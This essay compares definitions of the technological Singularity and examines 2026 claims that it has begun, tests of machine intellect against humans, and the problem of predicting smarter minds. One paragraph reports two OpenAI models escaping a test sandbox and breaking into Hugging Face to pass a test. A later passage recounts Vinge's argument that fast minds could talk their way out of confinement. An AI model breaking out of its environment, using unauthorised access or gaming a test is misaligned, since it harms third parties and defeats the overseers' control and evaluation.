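The differences between the definitions are clearest in particular cases. In the first column of the table, human engineers take fifty years to build a superintelligence, and the economy grows at its usual pace throughout. In the second, ordinary people with better tools double output every few months. In the third, a machine improves itself into a superintelligence within a year, transforms the world, and behaves as forecasters said it would. The last column covers AI in late 2026.

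| Definition | Superintelligence over 50 years | Explosive growth without superintelligence | Superintelligence, correctly forecast | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verticality | No | Yes | Yes | In some fields |
| Superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Unpredictability | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | No | No | Yes | Early signs |
| Kurzweil | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
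| Wood | No | No | No | No |

Vinge belongs in the Superintelligence row because he says that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. If he also meant that the old models must fail, he would not count the correctly forecast superintelligence as a Singularity either. Chalmers belongs with the intelligence explosion, although his conclusion that there will be AI++ within centuries would be true in the fifty-year case if the engineers reached AI++.

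By 2026, mathematics was changing extremely fast. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers in October, addressing more than 370 open problems. The wider economy was not changing as fast. *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen*, from the investors' newsletter MBI Deep Dives, would expect real growth of at least 5% a year in a singularity, and notes that the US Congressional Budget Office forecasts less than 2%. That forecast may be wrong, but forecasters evidently still consider some outcomes much more likely than others.

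On the intelligence explosion, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that AI was helping to build its successors while people still chose the research goals and checked the results. The same article quotes Elon Musk, one of the most emphatic believers, as saying that AI is "already superhuman at many things", but superintelligence usually means surpassing humans at virtually everything.

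### Claims that the Singularity has begun

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made one of the first prominent claims of this kind in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." By "event horizon" he seems to have meant a point of no return, because he still made predictions about what would follow. He expected 2026 to bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", thought that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world, and was confident that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. The mathematics of 2026 has borne out the first forecast, so a prediction horizon had not yet arrived, at least for a well-informed person looking a year ahead.

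Altman's essay belongs mainly to the Accelerating Change school. He adds a feedback loop, in which researchers use AI to do AI research, and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no system yet rewrites itself unaided. He also writes that progress looks vertical to anyone looking forward and flat to anyone looking back, but is "one smooth curve". This is true of any exponential. A quantity that doubles every year will be 1,024 times larger in ten years, whatever the starting year, so the curve ahead looks equally steep from every point and has no special date at which a takeoff could start or a horizon could lie. Altman's horizon is compatible with his smooth curve only if it marks something other than the pace of progress, such as society's commitment to going on.

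By July 2026 Altman was blunter. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," and recalling that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment, not very seriously, at the lunch table. He does not define the term in the quoted remarks. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

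Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in did not prove that the Singularity had arrived. The models were pursuing a task that people had set them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. In his view, a Singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. None of the definitions in the table requires this independence. For example, a superintelligence that did exactly as it was told would satisfy Bostrom's second component.

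Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had been saying much the same as Altman since January. He announced that "we have entered the Singularity" and called 2026 the year of the Singularity (Electrek, 2026). On another podcast, he described it as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). In February, he saw the beginning of the Singularity in a social network where AI agents talk to one another (Ma, 2026).

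A society can pass a point of no return slowly, without superhuman minds or an unknowable future. Farming, for example, spread over thousands of years and became irreversible once populations had grown too large to live by hunting and gathering. Musk's claim could therefore be true without a Singularity in any of the senses in the table. His timing also deserves some caution, since Electrek notes that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026.

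Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, is more careful. In May 2026 he said that people would look back and realise that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (quoted in full in Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*). Foothills come before the mountain, so he should not be counted among those who say that the Singularity has already happened. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes the term as inconsistent and no longer much used among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

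The payments company Stripe (2026) gives the most exact date. It told its investors in August that it had decided "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Stripe set aside "millenarian forecasts" and explained that it had simply seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms. Kahn reports Stripe's figures that incorporations through its service for new companies more than doubled, and that sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump it had ever recorded.

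This is Verticality on a small scale, but the word "inflection" is misleading because Stripe uses it to mean a sudden turn upwards, while Sandberg's inflexion point is where growth begins to slow. Stripe's customers are also an unusual sample because, according to the letter, innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US census data, which found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 and hardly any change in the formation of larger ones. This is a real shift in who starts businesses, but it is far from a transformation of human life.

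In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most carefully argued claim that the Singularity has started. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the Singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and says that 2026 has brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". His evidence includes AI systems that operate laboratory equipment, viruses that researchers have designed from scratch with AI, and AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, among them the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

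Clark quotes Vinge's line about discarding our models but keeps using his own. He tells the economists to expect faster progress, great wealth and great peril, and discusses how countries can share in the benefits. His claim does not depend on a completed intelligence explosion. In a conversation that Wisdom of Crowds recorded a few months earlier, he said that, if pressed, he would name 2028 as the year AI might begin to design its own successors.

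Clark's claim is the easiest of these to check, because we can observe whether people are keeping up. In mathematics they are already behind. Some of the mathematicians in Kahn's report expect to spend months, perhaps years, working through OpenAI's October proofs to find out what they mean. But they expect to understand the proofs eventually, so the proofs are not incomprehensible in the sense that Vinge's strong claim requires.

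## What it means for a machine to be a human's intellectual peer

Good and Vinge both expected a machine that equals a human to appear shortly before one that surpasses every human. Neither said how anyone would recognise the first machine. "Peer intelligence" is not an established technical term, and no agreed test defines it. The phrase is useful if it means a machine intellect roughly equal to a human's in some respect that the speaker states. Four respects are common:

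- Nobody can tell the machine from a person in conversation.
- Its abilities match a person's across a wide range of tasks.
- It is as likely as a person to be right about a given question.
- It has the same general capacity to learn and understand.

A machine can be a human's peer in one of these respects and far above or below the human in another.

### Passing for human in conversation

Alan Turing proposed a conversational test for machines in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing expected the test to be hard because the interrogator can raise almost any subject. He also thought that people who could not tell the two apart would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

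Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version of the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. The interrogator talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the human. Some of the language models received only brief instructions. Others also received a persona: a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short messages and does not know much about the world. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine as the human at these rates:

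| Machine | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. They chose GPT-4.5, with its persona, over the real person 73% of the time. It passed because it fitted their idea of a human better than the real people did. Strictly speaking, the two were distinguishable, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would usually have found the human.

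The Turing test is a poor measure of intellect. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Turing foresaw this problem and suggested that the machine would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes. A machine much cleverer than a person has to hide this to pass, so the test cannot distinguish a peer from a superior. Jones and Bergen conclude that it measures how humanlike a machine is, and measures intelligence only indirectly.

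### Matching a person's abilities

Psychologists have measured human abilities for over a century, but researchers who argued about artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly ignored that work, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew on it to define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its mental abilities.

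Their method relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to go together in people. The method takes ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth 10% of a total score. Each ability covers several narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes deduction, planning and working out what other people believe. Testers evaluate the AI on versions of the tasks that psychologists give to people, and a score of 100% means AGI. The method compares the AI with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people, and leaves out physical skills.

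GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and six for hearing. It earned four each for vision, working memory and recalling what it knows, and three for speed. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the leading models of late 2026 have no official score.

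*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that fixing the ten areas beforehand is useful because it stops a developer from choosing only the areas in which its system does well. But it notes that the definition does not require the system to cope with unfamiliar conditions and leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

The score also has a ceiling, so a model that solves textbook calculus problems and one that proves famous conjectures can both earn ten points for mathematics. Superhuman mathematics therefore cannot make up for missing memory, but averaging still allows odd results. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage. It gets nine points for speed, though Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information deserves to be called generally intelligent.

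A person can be other people's peer in reasoning and still fall far short of them in learning, as Henry Molaison did. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he still scored above average on IQ tests. He could hold an intelligent conversation, but he needed care for the rest of his life.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also argues that an average hides imbalances between abilities. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 drops from 57% to 0%. Both figures come from the same test results, and testing cannot settle whether strengths should make up for weaknesses.

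### Being equally likely to be right

Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" for someone as likely as you are to be right about a given question, though their definitions differ slightly. Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) requires peers to know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well, and to be equals in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. In Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

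Elga's version is easier to apply to machines because it does not mention how anyone thinks. But under it, whether someone is your peer depends on the subject. In Elga's example, an adviser is your peer in arithmetic but not in disputes about euthanasia.

Elga argues that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend watch horse races, and you consider her as good a judge as you are. You are sure horse A won, and she is equally sure horse B did. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict, the same would be true in every such disagreement. After a hundred of them, you could conclude, without checking any results, that you had been right about seventy times and she about thirty, which would make you the better judge. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that you should be 50% confident that you are right.

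David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, also thinks that peers who disagree should move their views closer together. People respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence, so being rational includes allowing for one's own errors, and a disagreement is a chance to do so.

Kelly disagreed, arguing that if you have examined the evidence thoroughly, the mere fact that a peer rejects your conclusion need not make it less reasonable to keep it. He thought the answer depends on who judged the evidence correctly. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) takes a position between the two, in which a reasonable person weighs both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees.

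Elga's view allows some exceptions. If you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you may trust your own answer, because before doing the sum you would have said that if her answer struck you as insane, she had probably made the mistake. Your prior expectations also determine how much to trust a superior. If you think beforehand that an adviser would be right in 90% of your disagreements, you should be 90% confident in her answer when you do disagree. But the restaurant exception is risky with a superior, because her answer may look insane only because you failed to follow it.

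#### Two reasoners with the same average

Suppose Anna and a machine each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about algebra and 100 about what a contract requires. Anna gets 70 algebra questions and 90 contract questions right, while the machine gets 90 algebra questions and 70 contract questions right. Both score 160 out of 200, or 80%.

Over the whole set, Anna and the machine are epistemic peers in Elga's sense. Each answered 160 questions correctly, so after subtracting the questions both got right, the number that only Anna got right equals the number that only the machine got right. When the two disagree, each is therefore right half the time. This holds for any two reasoners with the same average accuracy, whatever mistakes they make.

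If a question that is hard for one is no harder than average for the other, then in algebra Anna and the machine both get the same 63 questions right, the machine alone gets another 27, Anna alone gets 7, and both fail on 3. They disagree on 34 questions, and the machine is right on 27 of them, or 79%. In contracts, the figures are reversed. Anna and the machine are therefore peers only for someone who does not know what a question is about.

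The other readings also give different results. Anna and the machine are equal on average but not in each ability. An interrogator could tell them apart by setting enough algebra problems. Their scores don't show how quickly either would learn a third subject.

Their differences also make them useful to each other. If Anna uses the machine's answers in algebra and it uses hers in contracts, both will be right 90% of the time. Anna would not become more accurate by consulting someone who made exactly the same mistakes as she does.

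### Learning and understanding in general

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They put it in a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment it might face. V is the agent's expected score in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one that takes ten extra bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find the shortest description in every case. Two agents can reach the same total by doing well in different environments, as Anna and the machine did.

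A more practical approach is to give people and machines an unfamiliar task without instructions and see who works it out. The ARC Prize Foundation released a set of such tasks, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Harvey (2026) reported at the time, in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 all scored under 1%, while people scored 100%. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in December. But they show that a system can do expert work in familiar fields and still learn badly in new ones.

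Some thinkers hold that the capacity to understand has no higher levels, so anyone who has it could in principle understand anything. On this view, a machine that was a peer in understanding could surpass people only in things like speed and memory.

### The uneven abilities of AI in late 2026

Three results from late summer and autumn 2026 show that AI is far from having a single level of ability. In mathematics, QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. Few if any mathematicians could do as well across so many fields.

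*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, and the same coding agent carried out the work for both. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem.

The third result points the other way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match or beat the model's score about one time in 25. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that mastered FrontierMath, scored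 below it.

The safety test measures agreement with experts, so a machine with better judgement than theirs could lose marks for disagreeing with them. But such a machine would probably still agree with them on the easy pairs, and a score near chance suggests these models do not. Mathematics is also easier to train for, because a computer can check a proof, while the value of a research proposal may take years to become clear.

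In Elga's sense, the best models are superior to most people in mathematics but inferior to experts in judging safety proposals. Averaging their performance in the two areas would give a figure close to human level, which would be inaccurate for both.

### The dispute over whether human-level AI exists

In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they used three increasingly demanding levels of evidence, much as people do when they judge one another. The first level is literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at international olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people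 achieve. Chen and his colleagues found that the best language models had reached the first two levels.

Chen and his colleagues argue largely by rejecting requirements for general intelligence that no human meets, such as knowing everything or mastering every task. People have false memories and biases, so they don't think making things up disqualifies AI models. They also don't think intelligence requires a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was not considered less intelligent for it. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

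Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their response in *Nature*. They object that a benchmark tests a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and that developers increasingly train their systems for the benchmarks. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that they could reason abstractly.

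Their best evidence is a comparison in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The two often gave the same ratings, but the ratings alone hid a difference. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people became less confident or declined to judge, while the models stayed confident.

This evidence shows why agreement on the questions tested so far is a weak guide to agreement on the next one, especially if it is unusual, but it does not show that the models lack intelligence. Other parts of the reply are less convincing now. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors dismissed AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the machines had recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. By the autumn AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

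The two sides mean different things by human-level intelligence, so both could be right about the same machine. Chen and his colleagues ask whether a system performs well in many fields. Their critics, citing Legg and Hutter, ask whether it can pursue goals reliably in situations nobody prepared it for.

They also leave open which humans to compare a machine with. Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI" use people skilled at the task in question. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI beats half of these people across a wide range of mental tasks, an "expert" one beats 90%, and a superintelligence beats them all. The 2025 version placed existing AI below "competent". Todd supports using skilled people because employers do not hire people at random. Chen's standard is easier to meet, since most individuals are unskilled at most things.

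The argument resumed in September over GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and that Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester complains that Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition with Hendrycks, has since moved to a stricter list of ten requirements, some of which look more like superintelligence.

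### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge required superhuman minds for the Singularity, so he would not have applied the term to machines that had only reached human level, even if everyone agreed that they had. He described two kinds of superhuman mind, weak and strong, which differ from human minds in different ways.

Vinge introduced the weak kind, which is only faster than a human mind, to argue that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He asks readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoners would have almost two years to think for every minute that passed for their masters. Within a few years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

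A weakly superhuman mind could therefore be dangerous and hard to predict, and no person could follow all of its thoughts. But a person with enough patience could follow any one of them, because each would be a thought that a human could have had.

To suggest how far the strong kind goes beyond mere speed, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight if the dog's mind ran at very high speed. He evidently expected the answer to be no. A dog cannot do algebra, for example, and running its mind faster would not change that.

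The comparison shows that speed does not supply an ability that is entirely missing, but it does not show that humans lack any such ability. Vinge added in brackets that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He left this remark out of another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), but it is important because a human-equivalent machine with access to its own program might be able to study and redesign its own mind, which a dog cannot do. Weak superhumanity could then lead to the strong kind.

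In 1998 Vinge described a mixture of the two, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. This part would make the decisions, and a vast unconscious organisation would supply it with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Vinge's account implies that someone who talked to the self-aware part might think they had met a peer, although the whole system would be far more creative and competent than any human.

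### From parity to superiority

Vinge thought parity mattered because he expected superiority to follow very soon. Damien Broderick also moves from parity to superiority in *Excerpts from The Spike*, where he asks what people would build five months after the first machine reaches parity, or what the machine itself would build. He argues that once the machine directs its own development, with its speed and storage doubling every eighteen months or faster, it becomes superhuman very quickly by historical standards.

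Doubling a machine's speed every eighteen months makes it about a hundred times faster in ten years. This speedup alone produces only weak superhumanity. Broderick's conclusion depends on the machine improving the design of its mind as well as the hardware.

At the 1998 symposium, Max More doubted this step for the same reason. He agreed that faster hardware would make a human-level AI weakly superhuman, but he saw no reason to expect strong superhumanity to follow easily. The world already contained millions of human-level minds, some of which studied intelligence for a living, and they had not raised it to a higher level. A machine at the same level would also be held back by its limited imagination and by having to wait for the results of experiments. If it thought faster than one person, a community of people could keep up by dividing the work. More concluded that without fundamentally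 better ideas about intelligence, the step might take years, decades or even centuries.

One reply is that machines can think faster, but More's point about experiments limits how much speed can help. If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, a researcher who thinks a million times faster finishes only about twice as fast. Choosing experiments better helps more. If Opus 5.5's advantage of 2.3 applied to the whole project, which is a large extrapolation from eight problems, waiting would shrink from 50% to 22% of the original time, and a very fast thinker would finish about 4.6 times as fast. Experiments on AI are also mostly computer programs, which run faster on better hardware, so their waiting time is less fixed than that of a biologist who has to grow cells.

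In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Making a machine a hundred times as powerful would then add a fixed amount of effectiveness, and adding the same amount again would take another hundredfold increase. He did not claim that the law was true, but offered it as a reason why people in 2050 might say that human-level machines had always been impossible. Such a law would also slow the step beyond human level.

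The ability to copy programs is a stronger reply to More's point about communities. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while copying a program that can do the same work takes minutes or hours. Only the computers available to run the copies limit their number. Building one such program could therefore produce a research community larger than any people have assembled.

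Whether a large community is also wise depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If 101 reasoners each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. If all 101 are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Copies can divide up work they already know how to do, but they are worse than a varied group at catching one another's mistakes or finding the fundamentally new idea that More considered necessary. Developers can reduce the problem by training the copies differently.

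The most direct reply is machine-led research, and AI already does part of the work of improving AI. A machine researcher can change a program, test thousands of variants and keep the best without knowing in advance why it works, whereas people who study the brain can do very little to rebuild it. More's main evidence has also weakened since 1998. Researchers with ordinary human minds have now built machines that surpass nearly everyone in mathematics, apparently without a complete theory of intelligence, though they made this progress one field at a time rather than by raising intelligence as a whole.

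A machine with such uneven abilities matches people in everything only when its weakest ability reaches human level, and by then its other abilities may be far above that level. The first machine to be a human's peer in every respect would therefore already be superhuman in most. Good and Vinge pictured a machine that first equals a human and then overtakes one, but in this case there would be no period of general parity, and the date on which the last weakness disappeared might matter little.

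Machines becoming better than people at designing machines would matter much more, since Good's intelligence explosion depends on that ability. The evidence from 2026 on this is mixed. Machines now choose experiments better than the experts who were tested, but they are worse than experts at judging which safety research is worth doing.

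## Whether anyone can predict a mind smarter than their own

Anyone who tries to foresee the world after the Singularity is trying to predict minds more capable than their own. Some writers think this alone creates a prediction horizon. Their best argument is about chess:

1. If you could always predict a better chess player's moves, you could play as well as that player by making the moves you predicted.
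2. You cannot play as well as that player.
3. So you cannot always predict that player's moves.
4. After the Singularity, minds better than yours at almost everything will shape the future.
5. So you cannot predict the future.

The first three steps hold, with some qualifications. The last step does not follow, because people can often predict the outcome of a series of actions without being able to predict the actions themselves.

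### Copying a better player

Yudkowsky helped to found Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI. Its article *Vinge's Principle* applies the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could have played at least as well as it did. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance. The article generalises from this that, where perfect play is impossible, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

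The argument holds only if the predictor is always right. A club player can predict many of Deep Blue's moves, for instance when it has only one sensible way to recapture a piece. Suppose she is right 90% of the time. Over a game of 40 moves, her chance of being right every time is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. She would miss about four moves, and those may be the ones that win the game. She can therefore predict most of Deep Blue's moves and still play far worse.

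The principle also does not apply to very simple games. In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence has no better moves than a child who has learned to force a draw, and the child may well be able to predict what the superintelligence will play.

Another objection, from a reader of the Arbital article, is that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and find out exactly what it will do. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes. Another computer could reproduce the search in time, which is why Arbital limits the principle to prediction without machine aid. People may one day use one AI to predict another, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the predictions.

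Vinge's Principle explains Vinge's difficulty as a novelist. To write a superhuman character, an author has to work out what the character says and does, and an author who could do that would be as clever as the character. A forecaster usually has the easier task of predicting who will win, rather than what the winner will do next.

Machines that design smarter machines would face the same limit. Each generation in Good's intelligence explosion would have to approve its successor without knowing exactly what that successor would do, and would need more general reasons to trust it.

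### Predicting the result without the moves

*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay in Yudkowsky's Sequences, uses the example of a friend driving you to the airport in an unfamiliar city to explain how the outcome of a process can be predictable when none of its steps are. You cannot tell whether she will turn left or right at the next junction, yet you are confident that you will arrive. For this you need to know that she wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but you do not need to know the route or even where in the city you started.

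A chess beginner who tries to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to a beginner, and would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. The beginner's belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't affect which move they predict, but it does affect who they predict will win.

This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. As an opponent gets stronger, you become less sure of the next move and more sure of the result. The rating system that chess players use, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, puts numbers on the second half. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

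E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 0.5. A player rated 400 points above the opponent expects 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and one rated 800 points above expects 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A spectator who could guess fewer than half of the stronger player's moves can therefore still be almost certain of the result.

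Even an almost certain prediction can fail. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) covers a game at the Asian Esports Chess Cup in which a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. Elite grandmasters are rated around 2700, so the gap was probably a little over 800 points. An expected score of 0.99 allows for about one such loss per hundred games.

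The moves of an opponent who plays at random are also hard to predict, but you would expect that opponent to lose. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every option, such as 5% to a move that seems to throw away its queen. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both machines.

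If Deep Blue makes the strange queen move, you should suspect a trap you have not seen and become more confident that you will lose. If RandomBlue makes it, you should take the queen. If RandomBlue has a 5% chance of a blunder like this on each of 40 moves, it will make at least one in 87% of games. You can expect Deep Blue's surprises to hurt your chances and RandomBlue's usually to help them because you know how each machine chooses its moves, even though you cannot calculate where most of those moves lead.

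A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that there is nothing special about this. The same is true of a fair coin, which has no intelligence. Nobody can predict a single toss, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

The objection is right that unpredictable steps can add up to a predictable total without any intelligence. The coin's total is predictable because chance results in one direction tend to cancel those in the other, though later tosses would do nothing to correct the count if someone secretly turned over 1,000 tails. But your friend's arrival is predictable because she responds to whatever gets in the way. If someone closes a road to the airport, she takes another.

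### When the goal is unknown

Your confidence that you will reach the airport depends on knowing where your friend wants to go. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that she is driving to the airport and a 30% chance that she is taking you to a surprise party. If she reaches her destination 99% of the time, your chance of arriving at the airport is 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%. A perfect driver would raise it only to 70%. Once an agent is competent, more competence barely improves the forecast, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about its goal.

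Bostrom drew a hopeful conclusion from this point in his comment for Hanson's symposium. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so may be able to influence those minds' values. Since such minds could reshape the world to suit their values, the world would probably settle into a state that ranks very highly under some set of values. Forecasters could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is built, and describe the world each would lead to.

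To predict a superintelligence's behavior from the values people give it, forecasters would have to know which people will be influential and whether those people can give a machine the values they intend. The values would also have to be definite enough to yield a forecast. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that a system's goal may be known only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Two people could both be certain that a superintelligence has this goal and will achieve it, yet expect very different worlds.

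### When several superior agents compete

The Elo formula calculates expected scores from only the difference between two players' ratings. Two beginners with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and so do two equally rated superhuman engines. Similarly, if several equally capable superintelligences want incompatible things, a human observer who knows all their goals and abilities still can't tell which will prevail. Under Vingean uncertainty, the observer can make a confident forecast only when one side is clearly stronger or when the strong agents want the same result.

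A clearly stronger player can still lose games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that taught itself chess, was stronger than Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, but lost 24 of their 1,200 games, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

An observer can still predict some features of a contest between equals. Two superhuman chess engines, for example, will rarely give up a queen for nothing. Bostrom expected that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of what competing superintelligences would do. If each has something that the other values more, they have a reason to trade. Such predictions cover general patterns of behaviour but not who ends up with the most power, which may be what people most want to know.

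### When the outcome is not defined

The rules of chess define a win, a draw and a loss, so the prediction that Deep Blue will win is easy to state. But even in chess, the prediction covers only the result Deep Blue is designed to achieve. A beginner who plays Deep Blue can be sure of being checkmated without knowing where the losing king will stand, how many pawns will be left, or how long the game will take. These details affect Deep Blue's choice of moves only as means to winning, so its skill does not make them easier to predict.

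In chess, nobody else cares about the features of the outcome that a player ignores, but in the world at large, the features an agent ignores may matter a great deal to other people. Suppose that a superintelligence sets out to end malaria and everyone correctly expects it to succeed. It might do so with a vaccine, by exterminating mosquitoes, or by moving everyone out of the tropics. The forecast "there will be no malaria" is correct in all three cases, but people could infer almost nothing from it about what life will be like. Yampolskiy similarly writes that there are endless paths to any desirable state of the world, most of them with harmful side effects.

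The reply to the chess argument is therefore strongest for forecasts about an agent's own goal and much weaker for forecasts about everything else, including most of what a historian or novelist would want to describe.

### When the advantage is too small

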